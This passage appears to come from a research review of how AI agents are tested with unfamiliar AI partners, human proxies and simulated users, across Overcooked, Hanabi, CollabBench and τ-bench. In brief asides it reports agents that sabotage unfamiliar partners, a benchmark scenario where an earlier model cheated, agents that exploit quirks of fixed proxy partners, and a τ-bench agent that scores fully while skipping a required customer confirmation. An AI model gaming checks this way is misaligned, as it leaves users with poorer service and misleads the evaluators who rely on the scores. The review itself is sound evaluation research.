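This comparison is harder to interpret for language models than for game agents. Separate training runs of one method usually produce equally skilled agents, so a large drop in cross-play suggests that their conventions clash. Language models differ widely in skill, so when o3's score falls from 0.88 with a copy to 0.77 with GPT-4.1-mini, the weaker partner alone could explain the loss. A rough correction is to compare the mixed pair with the average of the two models' self-play scores, about 0.64 here. The mixed pair beat that average when o3 started and fell just short of it, at 0.62, when GPT-4.1-mini started.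 Averaging over every pairing in a complete grid, as in the maze table, also helps correct for differences in skill.

None of this measures how well people can work with the agent. Cross-play gives S − X, the points lost in moving from copies to other models, but not X − H, the further change with people. Models may cooperate by means that people lack. Aharon and colleagues found that models can agree by relying on the order of a list. Models also readily adopt each other's notation and can process a message that lists all 36 cells of a maze, which a person might skim. But a person might have noticed that the two copies of Grok-3 were reading coordinates differently, or told the copies of GPT-4o to accept the checking tool's results. The human-partner score could therefore be lower or higher than the cross-play score.

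Game Arena, a public leaderboard described in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), keeps adding new models and ranks them on ten games. In its two team games, Word Association and Coin Game, a model's teammate is always another copy of it. A win shows that one pair of copies beat another, so testing newer models this way doesn't settle whether they can work with people. Hernandez and Wilson suggest extending their puzzles to pairs of people and person-agent pairs, which would give human-partner scores on tasks that already have self-play scores.

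## Experiments that vary the partners in training and testing

Researchers who can't test every agent with people can at least vary its AI partners. Training with varied partners might teach an agent to work with unfamiliar ones, and testing with them might expose weaknesses that don't appear when the agent plays with copies of itself. Both uses depend on how the partners differ rather than how many there are. Fifty agents that follow the same convention are effectively one partner, because an agent that has learned to work with any of them can work with the rest.

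### Number and variety

Suppose 50 partners in the lever game all pull lever 3. An agent that pulls lever 3 scores 1.0 with everyone. If half of the partners pull lever 7 instead, no single choice averages more than 0.5, although an agent that knew its partner in advance would still score 1.0. For a set of partners *p*, the value of knowing the partner is

V = (the average over *p* of the highest possible J(a, p)) − (the highest possible average of J(a, p) over *p*).

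The first term allows a different agent *a* for each partner, and the second requires one agent for all of them. V is 0 for the first set and 0.5 for the second. V would also be 0.5 with two partners, one on each lever, so the other 48 don't increase it.

Nobody can calculate V in a large game, so researchers often look at how badly the partners score with each other instead. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) uses this idea in a training method called CoMeDi, in which each new partner learns to score well with its copy and badly with the partners already in the set. That goal alone would reward an agent for recognizing that it isn't playing with its copy and refusing to cooperate, so CoMeDi also discourages this sabotage.

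Partners can differ in several ways, and each makes a different demand on the agent:

| What varies | Example | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | A cook who often leaves finished soup in the pot | Make up for mistakes |
| Convention | A cook who always walks clockwise | Notice the rule and follow it |
| Capability | A cook who can make only two of six recipes | Find out what the partner can do |
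| Willingness to adapt | A cook who waits to see what others do | Decide whether to lead or follow |
| Communication style | A teammate who rarely sends messages | Learn from actions, and ask when necessary |

A set of partners can be varied in one of these respects and uniform in the rest.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, varied skill and, to some extent, convention. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has three steps:

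1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed, so that they may settle on different conventions.
2. Keep three frozen versions of each agent: one from before training, one from the point where it earned about half its final reward, and the finished one.
3. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96 versions. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adjust to them.

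The early versions took no extra work to produce, and the new agent did much worse without them. In Overcooked games with a human proxy, the agent and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 soups when it had trained with both the early versions and the 32 finished agents, but only 4.7 when it had trained with the finished agents alone. With an untrained partner that moved more or less at random, leaving the early versions out of training lowered the average from 8.6 to 1.0.

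The number of partners mattered much less. Increasing the number of self-play agents from 4 to 32 raised deliveries with the proxy from 8.4 to 10.6, but using 128 raised them only to 10.8. Four agents supply 12 versions, so training with 12 partners of mixed skill worked far better than training with 32 skilled ones.

Training with early versions of partners also helped the agent work with people. Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games across five kitchens. The participants delivered significantly more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with a self-play agent, a population-trained agent or a human-aware agent of the kind Carroll and colleagues built (p < .001 for each comparison). They also preferred it to all three, though the preference over the human-aware agent was barely significant (p = .047).

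Records of the games suggest why. People stood still for much of the time, as untrained self-play agents often do but fully trained ones rarely do. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also used both pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favored one.

The human-aware agent's practice partner learned from only half of the five games recorded for each kitchen, so the agent may have been weaker than it would have been with more data. The trial therefore shows that training with varied artificial partners can work better than training with a partner modeled on a small amount of human data, which is useful to anyone who can't collect more.

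However, all 32 agents learned to maximize the same reward, which limits their variety. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. Every self-play agent makes onion soup, so the Fictitious Co-Play agent never trains with a partner that makes tomato soup, and it disrupts the plan of a person who wants to make it. Training more self-play agents would not help, because they would all make onion soup too.

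### Unfamiliar states or conflicting conventions?

An agent can fail with an unfamiliar partner even when their conventions don't conflict. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a variation on the Cat & Dog game in which Alice must press one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can work out the animal whichever button she presses. Yet agents trained by self-play failed with unfamiliar partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got perfect scores with every partner.

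To find out how much of Overcooked's cross-play failure has this cause, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten with a modified procedure. They had the second ten play with each other and saved every tenth state of the kitchen. Each of these agents then trained with its own copy, but started every game from one of the saved states. The researchers refreshed the saved states ten times during training. The agents never learned from a game with a different partner, so they had no opportunity to agree on conventions.

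| Kitchen | Ordinary: with copies | Ordinary: cross-play | Modified: with copies | Modified: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The average difference between self-play and cross-play scores across the five kitchens fell from 57 points to about 26. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states explain most of the failure. This explanation fits Forced Coordination very well, but a difference of 71 points remains in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit. Cooks can circulate in either direction in both of those kitchens, so conflicting conventions could explain some of the remaining difference. The saved states came from the same ten agents that later met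 in cross-play, so they prepared the agents for those specific partners.

Given this finding, a method that raised cross-play scores in the original Overcooked kitchens may have made agents less easily confused without making them any better at working out a partner's conventions. The finding may also explain why early versions of agents are useful training partners in Fictitious Co-Play, since clumsy partners leave a kitchen in states that two experts would never reach.

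It is still worth making an agent harder to confuse if it will work with people. Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released, including the human-aware one. After a person left plates on several counters, these agents could stall in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion, even in Cramped Room, where ordinary self-play agents have almost no trouble with each other. The human trials are still valid measurements of how well people did with each agent, but a good result isn't evidence that the agent can handle a real clash of conventions.

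OvercookedV2 therefore adds kitchens in which cooks have to communicate. In one, only one cook can see which recipe to make, and pressing a button reveals it to the other but incurs a penalty. Agents trained by self-play avoided the penalty by using private signals, such as placing an ingredient on a counter. They averaged 154 points with copies of themselves and −55 in cross-play, where partners kept delivering the wrong dish. Training from varied starting states raised the cross-play score only to −17. Fictitious Co-Play had the best cross-play score, 46, but its agents scored just 64 with copies of themselves, so the small gap between the two scores partly reflects weak play. In another kitchen, where the cooks had to develop a signal during the game, none of the four methods tested averaged more than 6 in cross-play. The Fictitious Co-Play agents trained with a fairly small set of partners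 and might have done better with a larger one.

### Working out what kind of partner it is

A Fictitious Co-Play agent has to learn one way of playing that works with every partner. TALENTS, which Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, instead tries to identify the partner's type during the game. A model learns to summarize recorded play between varied agents, and a program groups the summaries into *K* types. The agent then learns a response to each type.

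During a game, every type starts with an equal weight. After each of the partner's moves, TALENTS updates the weights in two stages:

1. Multiply each type's weight by *p*^η, where *p* is the probability that this type would have made the move and η sets the speed of learning, and rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
2. Replace each weight *w* with (1 − α)*w* + α/*K*, where α is a small constant.

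The agent plays the response to the type with the highest weight. Suppose there are two types, with η = 1 and α = 0.1, and the partner picks up a plate, which the first type would do with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. The weights move from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2 in the first stage, then to 0.77 and 0.23 in the second. The second type's weight never falls below 0.05, however long the partner plays like the first type, so the agent can switch responses quickly. When Li and colleagues swapped the partner halfway through a game, a version without the second stage failed to adjust and its score dropped.

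The researchers compared TALENTS with an agent trained to work with a population of partners, much as in Fictitious Co-Play. They also compared it with an agent that used GAMMA, a method from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) that trains a model to generate new partners. In games with unfamiliar AI partners, TALENTS averaged 431 points, GAMMA 323 and the population-trained agent 195. The order reversed in Forced Coordination, where the population-trained agent scored 70, GAMMA 41 and TALENTS 28, perhaps because each cook in that kitchen has to stick to a fixed job.

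In the human trial, 119 people each played one four-minute round with each agent. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents (p < .05). People also rated TALENTS as a more fluent teammate than the population-trained agent and trusted it more, but its ratings were not significantly higher than GAMMA's. The reported statistics imply that, after exclusions, the score comparison included about 86 people and the ratings about 64, so a modest difference in ratings could easily have gone undetected. Because GAMMA also models a wide range of partners, TALENTS' higher score is decent evidence that inferring a partner's type during play helps when the partner is a person.

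### Partners that adapt

In all these training methods, the practice partners stop learning before the agent meets them, and many also ignore what the agent does. People adapt during a game, which can cause a new problem. If two cooks each wait for the other to choose a recipe, they may never start.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with fixed and adaptive partners in a version of Overcooked where each cook can reach only half the ingredients and the pair has to make any one of several salads. First-level agents train with scripted cooks that always make the same salad, and they learn to work with these cooks mostly by waiting to see what they make. The researchers then freeze the first-level agents and use them as partners to train a second-level agent, which learns to take the lead. Agents trained in the usual way with fixed partners succeeded about 95% of the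 time with such partners but only 35% to 63% of the time with adaptive ones. Training the same designs with adaptive partners raised their success rate with adaptive partners to between 68% and 92%.

Biswas and colleagues also tested ProAgent, which uses a language model, here GPT-6.1 Sol, to predict its partner's intentions and plan its own actions. The model received a written description of the kitchen and chose among actions such as "chop" and "deliver". It had no training on the game.

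| ProAgent's partner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Always makes the same salad | 100% |
| Adapts and can make every salad | 89% |
| Adapts but can make only some salads | 33% |

The drop from 100% to 89% could be due to chance (p = .06). When the partner could make everything, ProAgent only had to choose a salad and let the partner follow. In the last setting, each partner could make only two of the six salads, so it would be able to make a randomly chosen salad one time in three.

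The partners' limited capability alone can't explain the 33%, because the fixed partners were even more limited and ProAgent succeeded every time with them in the same larger kitchen. A fixed partner starts on its salad at once, which shows the agent what to make, while an adaptive partner tends to wait for the agent to lead and may then be unable to follow. ProAgent learned from experience, and its success rose from 16% in the first game with a partner to 46% in the fifth. The agent trained by NestRL succeeded 77% of the time in this setting, often by picking up one ingredient and watching how the partner reacted. But it had trained on the task, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the value of practice with adaptive partners than for a general weakness of language models.

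In a trial with 25 people, participants completed 79.6% of games with the NestRL agent and 52.0% with PACE, an earlier method for adapting to partners (p = .024). The success rate rose as a person played more games with the NestRL agent but stayed flat with PACE. No people played with ProAgent, so its three success rates apply only to AI partners.

### Partners with personalities

With language models, researchers can vary how partners talk as well as how they act. *CollabBench* (2026) tests agents in a cooking game and in a household game where two players search rooms for objects. To create partners, the researchers described characters with low, medium or high levels of each "Big Five" personality trait, such as openness. Several language models acted out these characters in the games. The researchers grouped similar behavior, summarized it in written profiles and discarded profiles that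 an AI judge found inconsistent. DeepSeek-V3.1 then played the partners in the remaining profiles, including anxious, indecisive and uncommunicative characters.

Teams whose partners had personalities needed 9.3% more steps in the household game and scored 23.1% lower in the cooking game than teams whose partners had none. In the cooking game, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each scored about 136 points, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 86.

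The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B with these partners, rewarding it both for finishing tasks and for messages and actions that an AI judge rated as helpful and empathetic. Its cooking score rose to about 101. When they trained it with partners that had no personality, it became more efficient but gradually stopped communicating, as though it were playing alone.

Fifteen people then played the household game with three versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the original, one trained only for efficiency, and the fully trained one. Both trained versions finished in fewer steps than the original. People rated the fully trained version as more helpful, trustworthy and empathetic, and called the efficiency-only version efficient but cold. This supports adding the second reward, but it doesn't show that training with varied personalities helped, because nobody played with a version trained without them.

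### Teammates who create problems

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) varies one teammate's behavior while keeping the task the same. Its Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, released in November 2026, has 240 tasks based on sources such as accident reports, clinical cases and recorded negotiations. A model first attempts each task alone with all the facts, then in a team where nothing goes wrong, and finally in a team where one teammate causes trouble. Only tasks the model can solve alone count towards its score.

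The difficult teammate follows a script. Language models classify each message from the model being tested, for example as complying or objecting, and that classification determines the teammate's next line. Every model therefore faces the same pressure in the same order. A program checks the final result.

All 18 models scored lower when a teammate caused trouble, with drops ranging from 20.2 points for Gemini 4 Argon to 46.6 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The best-performing model varied with the kind of trouble. The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the models.

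| What goes wrong | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teammate pushes for something unsafe | 98 | 97 | 93 | 94 |
| An earlier model cheated on the task | 98 | 84 | 64 | 86 |
| Nobody has taken on a necessary job | 73 | 87 | 72 | 23 |
| A teammate gets upset and withdraws | 53 | 43 | 56 | 13 |
| A teammate insists on a worse deal | 30 | 16 | 8 | 45 |

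Conflict was the hardest problem for the five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. With a reasonable teammate, they reached the deal with the highest combined value in 84% of runs. When the teammate used guilt and threatened to leave, they reached it in only 14%. They nearly always asked what the teammate needed, but accepted the teammate's worse offer in 81% of runs. The practical loss was small because the deals they reached still averaged 95% of the highest combined value.

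Failures to take initiative had a different cause. Usually, the model had never noticed what the team needed, which was true of 88 of 91 failures in a closer study of six models. When a model did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. The three closed models in that study took the initiative in 92% of runs on a quiet simulated workday and 72% on a busy one. An evaluation that gives an agent nothing else to do would miss this weakness.

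People also find some of these situations hard. Only one of the 13 human pairs whose negotiations Wu and colleagues adapted reached the best combined deal, although those people were bargaining for their own points. The benchmark can therefore show that a model does worse with a pushy teammate than with a reasonable one, but not that a person in its place would have done better.

### Do invented partners cover real people?

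Five personality traits with three levels each allow 243 combinations, but one model played all of CollabBench's final partners, so they may share habits that no personality description removes. A character described as careless may still read every word of a long message, unlike some of the people who negotiated with GPT-3.5.

The Big Five personality traits also leave out differences that affect cooperation directly, such as a cook's preference for tomatoes or a player's experience with the game. In the 2022 Hanabi trial, the best partner for a person depended on that person's experience with Hanabi.

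*CollabBench* reports two results in support of its simulated partners, though neither compares them with people. Agents' scores were similar when a different language model played the characters (correlation 0.82 in the household game), which shows that the two models portray the characters similarly. Characters who communicated well also did better than hesitant ones, as one would expect, which shows that the portrayals are plausible.

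The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark has a firmer basis, since many of its problems come from records of real events, but it provides little information about how often those problems occur. Its overall score weights all eight kinds of trouble equally, although a real team might face a busy day every week and misconduct once in ten years. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that real teammates vary more than scripted ones.

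Studying how people actually play gives a better starting point. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* compared CoMeDi's partners with people playing Overcooked and found that people followed several of the conventions CoMeDi had discovered. The convention that ordinary self-play finds suited only half of the situations in which the choice of convention mattered. A similar comparison could show which real behavior is missing from a set of invented personalities. CollabBench's 15 participants played the same household game as its simulated characters, so their recorded games would be a good place to start.

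## Tests against models of human play

Researchers can also train partners, known as human proxies, on records of real games. Most human proxies have learned from very few games. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, the test proxy for each Overcooked kitchen imitates only three to five recorded trials. By contrast, Dizdarević and colleagues had 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player Hanabi games when they built the partners for their 2025 benchmark, the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge.

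They released 3,079 of the games for entrants to train on but keep the proxies on a server. Each entrant registers in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games per player count. These limits make it hard to train an agent to exploit the proxies' quirks, which is a real risk with a fixed partner. Hu and colleagues warned in 2022 that an agent trained with an imitation model may discover odd moves that happen to improve the model's play but wouldn't work with people.

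### How the proxies learned

Training began with imitation. A neural network learned to predict a player's next move from everything that player had seen in the game so far. To play, it chose the move with the highest predicted probability.

When the resulting two-player models played with copies of themselves, one lost all three lives in 11% of games and the other in 18%. The three-player models did so in 76% and 66% of games. Imitation breaks down because a small mistake leads to a position that the recorded players rarely reached. The network has few examples of what to do there, so it is more likely to make another mistake. In the games they didn't lose, the two-player models averaged about 22.1 and 23.0 points, compared with 23.1 in the recorded human games, none of which scored zero. The two-player models' weakness therefore came almost entirely from the games in which they lost all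 three lives.

To fix this, Dizdarević and colleagues continued with self-play training, in which copies of the imitation model practised together and learned to score more. Practice of this kind can replace human conventions with private ones, so they added a penalty for departing from the imitated play. Training minimizes

L = (1 − λ) · L_RL + λ · D_KL(π_imitation(· | τ) ‖ π_proxy(· | τ)),

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, τ is what the player has seen so far, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight of the penalty. In each position, the penalty is

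D_KL = the sum over moves *a* of π_imitation(*a*) · ln[π_imitation(*a*) / π_proxy(*a*)].

Suppose the imitation model gives a 90% chance to playing a card and 10% to discarding it. A proxy that shifts to 80% and 20% incurs a penalty of about 0.04. One that reverses the probabilities to 10% and 90% incurs about 1.76. The proxy can therefore make small corrections with little penalty, but abandoning a human habit has to bring a large gain in score to be worthwhile.

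With λ between 0.1 and 0.3, each of the four finished proxies lost fewer than 0.4% of its games with a copy of itself. In a separate experiment, Dizdarević and colleagues trained several agents from one imitation model, changing only λ. The imitation model correctly predicted 67% of human moves in games it hadn't seen. The agent trained without the penalty predicted only 33%, and it scored well with its copy but poorly with the imitation model. The agent trained with λ = 0.2 predicted 63% and lost none of 5,000 games. With λ = 0.7, the agent predicted 67%, but 113 games ended in a score of zero.

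### Are the proxies human-like?

Dizdarević and colleagues compared the proxies' play with that of people. On unseen games, the two-player proxies' first choice matched the human move 63% of the time, compared with about 67% for the imitation models. The human move was among these proxies' four most likely choices 95% of the time. The three-player proxies matched 44% of moves, compared with 51% for imitation alone. When a hint token was available, the two-player proxies used one about as often as people did (45% and 48% of turns, compared with 47%).

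The proxies also played well with the imitation models. In three-player games, one imitation model averaged 7.2 points with copies of itself and 18.9 with two proxies. Stronger teammates alone don't explain the improvement, because an agent trained without the penalty rose only from 4.0 with copies of itself to 6.9 with two proxies.

These checks are less independent than they seem. Each proxy started as an imitation model, and the penalty kept it close to that model, so the two should play well together. The prediction test uses only positions that people reached with other people. In the challenge, the proxies face agents that make moves no experienced player would make, and a person might respond to those moves very differently from a proxy. The proxies use the history of the game, which Dizdarević and colleagues say lets them allow for a partner with different conventions. But they learned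 from games between people who shared a system and from practice with copies of themselves, so they had little opportunity to learn how people respond to an unfamiliar partner whose moves confuse them.

The proxies have yet to be tested in direct play with people, which Dizdarević and colleagues call the "ultimate validation". They propose comparing people's scores and experiences when they play with the proxies to those when they play with other people. Testing the same agents with both proxies and people, as *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) does in Overcooked, would also help because it can show whether the agents rank in the same order with both kinds of partner.

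### Two-player results

All scores in the challenge use the strict rule, so a lost game counts as zero.

| Agent paired with the two-player proxies | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The proxies themselves | 22.76 | 23 |
| Trained with an imitation model of the full dataset | 22.59 | 23 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained with an imitation model of the public games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
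| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| The proxies' training method, public games only | 12.76 | 15 |
| Plain self-play training | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the human conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 |
| Imitation of the public games | 2.12 | 0 |

The best score any agent could reach with the proxies is at least as high as the proxies' own score. So Off-Belief Learning, which starts from the literal meaning of hints, falls at least 1.7 points short of that best score, and Fictitious Co-Play falls at least 8.7 points short.

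Off-Belief Learning did this well without any human data, possibly because its later levels develop some of the same conventions as people. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) calculated how often each card play should fail if players relied only on the literal content of hints and the cards they could see. When people played a card immediately after a color hint on it, their failure rate was 40.9 percentage points lower than calculated. For a level-5 Off-Belief agent, one level above the agent in the challenge, the difference was 40.3 points. Both people and the agent evidently treat a color hint as a sign that the card is playable.

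Agents that predicted people's moves well did not necessarily cooperate well with the proxies. Among the entrants that took the optional prediction test, the model that imitated the public games predicted human moves best but cooperated worst. The agent trained with that model as its partner was one of the worst predictors but averaged 19.41 points. This is another reason not to rely on prediction accuracy alone when judging a proxy.

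Other-Play beat plain self-play training when paired with the proxies. This part of the ranking agrees with a 2020 human trial, in which the partners were board game club members.

### DeepSeek-R1's results

DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in January 2025, had no special training in Hanabi. Its average score rose from 5.43 to 9.91 when the prompt explained the human players' basic conventions, but its median score was zero in both cases.

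The strict rule pushes scores to extremes, so the median can be zero while the mean is near 10. If R1 played 100 games with the conventions in its prompt, a median of zero means that at least 51 games scored zero. A mean of 9.91 means 991 points in total, so the remaining games, at most 49, averaged at least 20.2. R1 and the proxy therefore generally either played well together or scored zero.

R1 played 100 games because of the cost, while the other agents played 1,000. Scores were split between zero and about 20, so the standard error over 100 games is roughly one point. R1's score of 9.91 is indistinguishable from the 10.16 for plain self-play training, but its gain from learning the conventions is too large to be easily explained by chance.

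In three-player games, R1 averaged 14.38 without the conventions and 14.62 with them, and the median was 18 in both cases. These were the highest scores of any entrant, although Off-Belief Learning didn't take part because no three-player version was available. The next best agent averaged 14.03, so R1's lead could easily be due to chance. The three-player proxies averaged 20.86 with one another.

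In some of the challenge's three-player games, the entrant controls two of the three seats, so part of the score can come from cooperation between copies of the same agent. This may have helped R1. However, the three-player prompt printed in the paper mistakenly gives the team three hint tokens and eight lives, instead of eight hint tokens and three lives. The prompt also includes the rule that losing three lives ends the game, and this contradiction may have encouraged R1 to take too many risks.

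### A subtraction that doesn't give a transfer gap

Ramesh and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points with a copy of itself in two-player games. That score uses the partial rule, under which a team keeps its points after its third mistake, while the model's 5.43 with the proxies uses the strict rule. The 8.77-point difference is therefore not a reliable measure of the transfer gap.

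To see how much this could matter, suppose that R1 lost its third life in 4 of its 10 games with a copy of itself and in 70 of its 100 games with the proxies, each time with 10 points on the stacks. These loss rates are invented, but they fit the published averages.

| Scoring | With a copy | With the proxies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial with a copy, strict with the proxies | 14.2 | 5.43 | 8.77 |
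| Strict for both | 10.2 | 5.43 | 4.77 |
| Partial for both | 14.2 | 12.43 | 1.77 |

In this example, mixing the rules gives a difference almost twice that of the strict rule and five times that of the partial rule. The real differences can't be calculated without the number of points on the stacks in each lost game.

Matching the rules would not be enough to make the two studies comparable, because they also used different prompts, and ten games with a copy are very few. Ramesh and colleagues note that R1 scored only about 6 points with copies of itself on another benchmark, SPIN-Bench. Most importantly, measuring a transfer gap requires a score with real people, and the proxies are only models of them.

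### Whom the proxies represent

All the proxies' training games came from one website, hanab.live, and from players who follow the H-Group conventions, a system that their community publishes and teaches. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that players combine the system's techniques differently depending on their ability, so the data contain a variety of styles. Even so, people who have never studied the system may interpret the same hints differently.

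Under one H-Group rule, a hint that touches several cards is an instruction about only one of them. Chen (2023), in *the depth of hanabi*, describes first playing at a summer math camp, where a hint meant "play all". If an agent suited to the proxies had hinted at two cards and meant only one, Chen's friends would have played both and might have lost a life.

The recorded players were also unusually successful. According to Fukushima and Puphal, the challenge's public two-player games average 23.45 points, while a broader sample from the same website averages 18.52. They caution that even the broader sample reflects taught rather than typical human play. A high score with the proxies is therefore best treated as a prediction about play with experienced H-Group players. It may be a poor guide to play with beginners, who did poorly even with human experts in the 2022 trial.

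The proxies may not fully represent H-Group players either. In a move called a finesse, a hint about one card signals that a player should play a different, unhinted card. When people played an unhinted card right after a color hint on another card, the literal risk of failure was 69.6%, but they failed only 5.7% of the time. Off-Belief agents almost never make this kind of play. Fukushima and Puphal found that models trained to imitate human games reproduce the common conventions but lose rarer ones like the finesse. They did not test the challenge's own proxies, which were also first trained by imitation. If those proxies lost the finesse too, Off-Belief Learning's score of 21.04 would overstate how well it would do with the people they imitate.

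### Newer language models

DeepSeek-R1 is the only language model in Dizdarević and colleagues' results, and it is nearly two years old. The documentation for the challenge (AH2AC2) links to a public leaderboard for new entries. Later studies of newer models in Hanabi have used other partners. Ramesh and colleagues, for example, tested models with copies of themselves and in mixed teams.

Hayler and colleagues used a smaller version of Hanabi to test models such as GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, again without the proxies. Most failures came from mismatched assumptions about conventions. Often, the player receiving a hint assumed that every hinted card would eventually be played, while the player giving it did not. This assumption comes from the H-Group's "Good Touch Principle", one of the conventions that Dizdarević and colleagues explained to R1. Explaining the conventions might therefore help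 newer models play with the proxies too, but R1's scores are a poor guide to how well those models would do.

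## Simulated users compared with real users

The Hanabi proxies learned from records of human play, but most simulated customers are general-purpose language models given only a prompt that describes a person and a goal. Developers use them to test assistants that will serve the public, so it matters whether the assistants do equally well with real people. Three studies from 2026 gave people and simulators the same tasks, two in customer service and one in medical advice.

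### How τ-bench scores a conversation

In τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the company's policy sometimes forbids what the simulated customer wants. For example, if a customer asks to change a basic economy flight, the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel the booking and make a new one.

When the conversation ends, a program calculates the reward:

r = r_action × r_output.

The first factor is 1 if the database ends up exactly as expected, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Each is otherwise 0. For the customer with the water bottle, the database must show the bottle being returned for a refund to her credit card, with no other change. The agent's messages must also contain "54.04" and "41.64", the amounts she could save with each of her two options.

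This rule is fast and objective, but Yao and colleagues point out that a full reward doesn't guarantee good service. An agent that returns the bottle without asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's policy and can still score 1.

The benchmark's consistency score uses the same reward. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimated chance that *k* attempts would all succeed is

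C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a 15/28 chance, or about 54%, of succeeding twice in a row. In 2024, an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its estimated chance of succeeding eight times in a row was only about 25%. One model plays the same customer in every attempt, so the attempts differ only through chance variations in what the two models write. Real customers with the same request differ in many other ways, and an agent could be less consistent with them.

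Later benchmarks have kept this basic design. *J-tau* (2026) describes a newer set of telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools, so the agent has to explain how to use them. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can build other agents that deal with people. Each simulated user is still a single language model with fixed requirements, which the paper lists as a limitation.

### The same tasks with 451 people

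Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people for each task. They also had 31 language models play the same customers. Twenty-seven were general-purpose models, and the other four were trained to simulate users or behave more like people. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, depending on the simulator. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. With 495 human conversations, chance could easily shift the human figure by about four points, but not by 14. However, 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, so the typical difference is smaller. None of the simulated customers ran on the agent's own model, so the difference is also not strictly a transfer gap.

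The human figure comes from fairly careful participants. The researchers kept only conversations in which an automated judge found that the person had played the customer and answered the survey responsibly. In a check on 51 conversations, the judge wrongly rejected 6 of 40 good ones and wrongly accepted 2 of 11 bad ones. Customers who lose track of what they want might have lowered the agent's success rate further.

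All four specialised simulators gave success rates below the human baseline, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to their difficulty in following complex instructions. One of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the customer-service agent. If a simulator forgets its role, the agent will fail more often, but for reasons that have little to do with real customers.

### What simulated customers do differently

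In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. The simulated conversation took three turns, and the human one took eight.

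Zhou and colleagues measured such differences with word lists and text patterns. The table gives some of the clearest ones.

| Behavior | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
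| Names, numbers and other identifiers per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |

Simulated users also tend to give information earlier than people do. On a subset of 50 tasks, people wrote 32% of their words in their first two messages, compared with 43% for GPT-5-mini. When something goes wrong, people are more likely than simulated users to complain or flatly reject what the agent has done. In one airline task, the agent brought up the wrong booking, and the participant repeated that it was wrong. GPT-4o, playing the user, apologized for not knowing which booking was right and offered to add bags to another one.

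Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. This is plausible, since an agent that receives all the information at once has less to ask and fewer chances to misunderstand. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of any one behavior, and not all simulators behave alike. On the 50-task subset, GPT-5-mini changed approach less often than people did, and both used emotional language in 1.3% of their messages. The word counts also cover whole conversations, so they don't measure how customers respond to a particular mistake.

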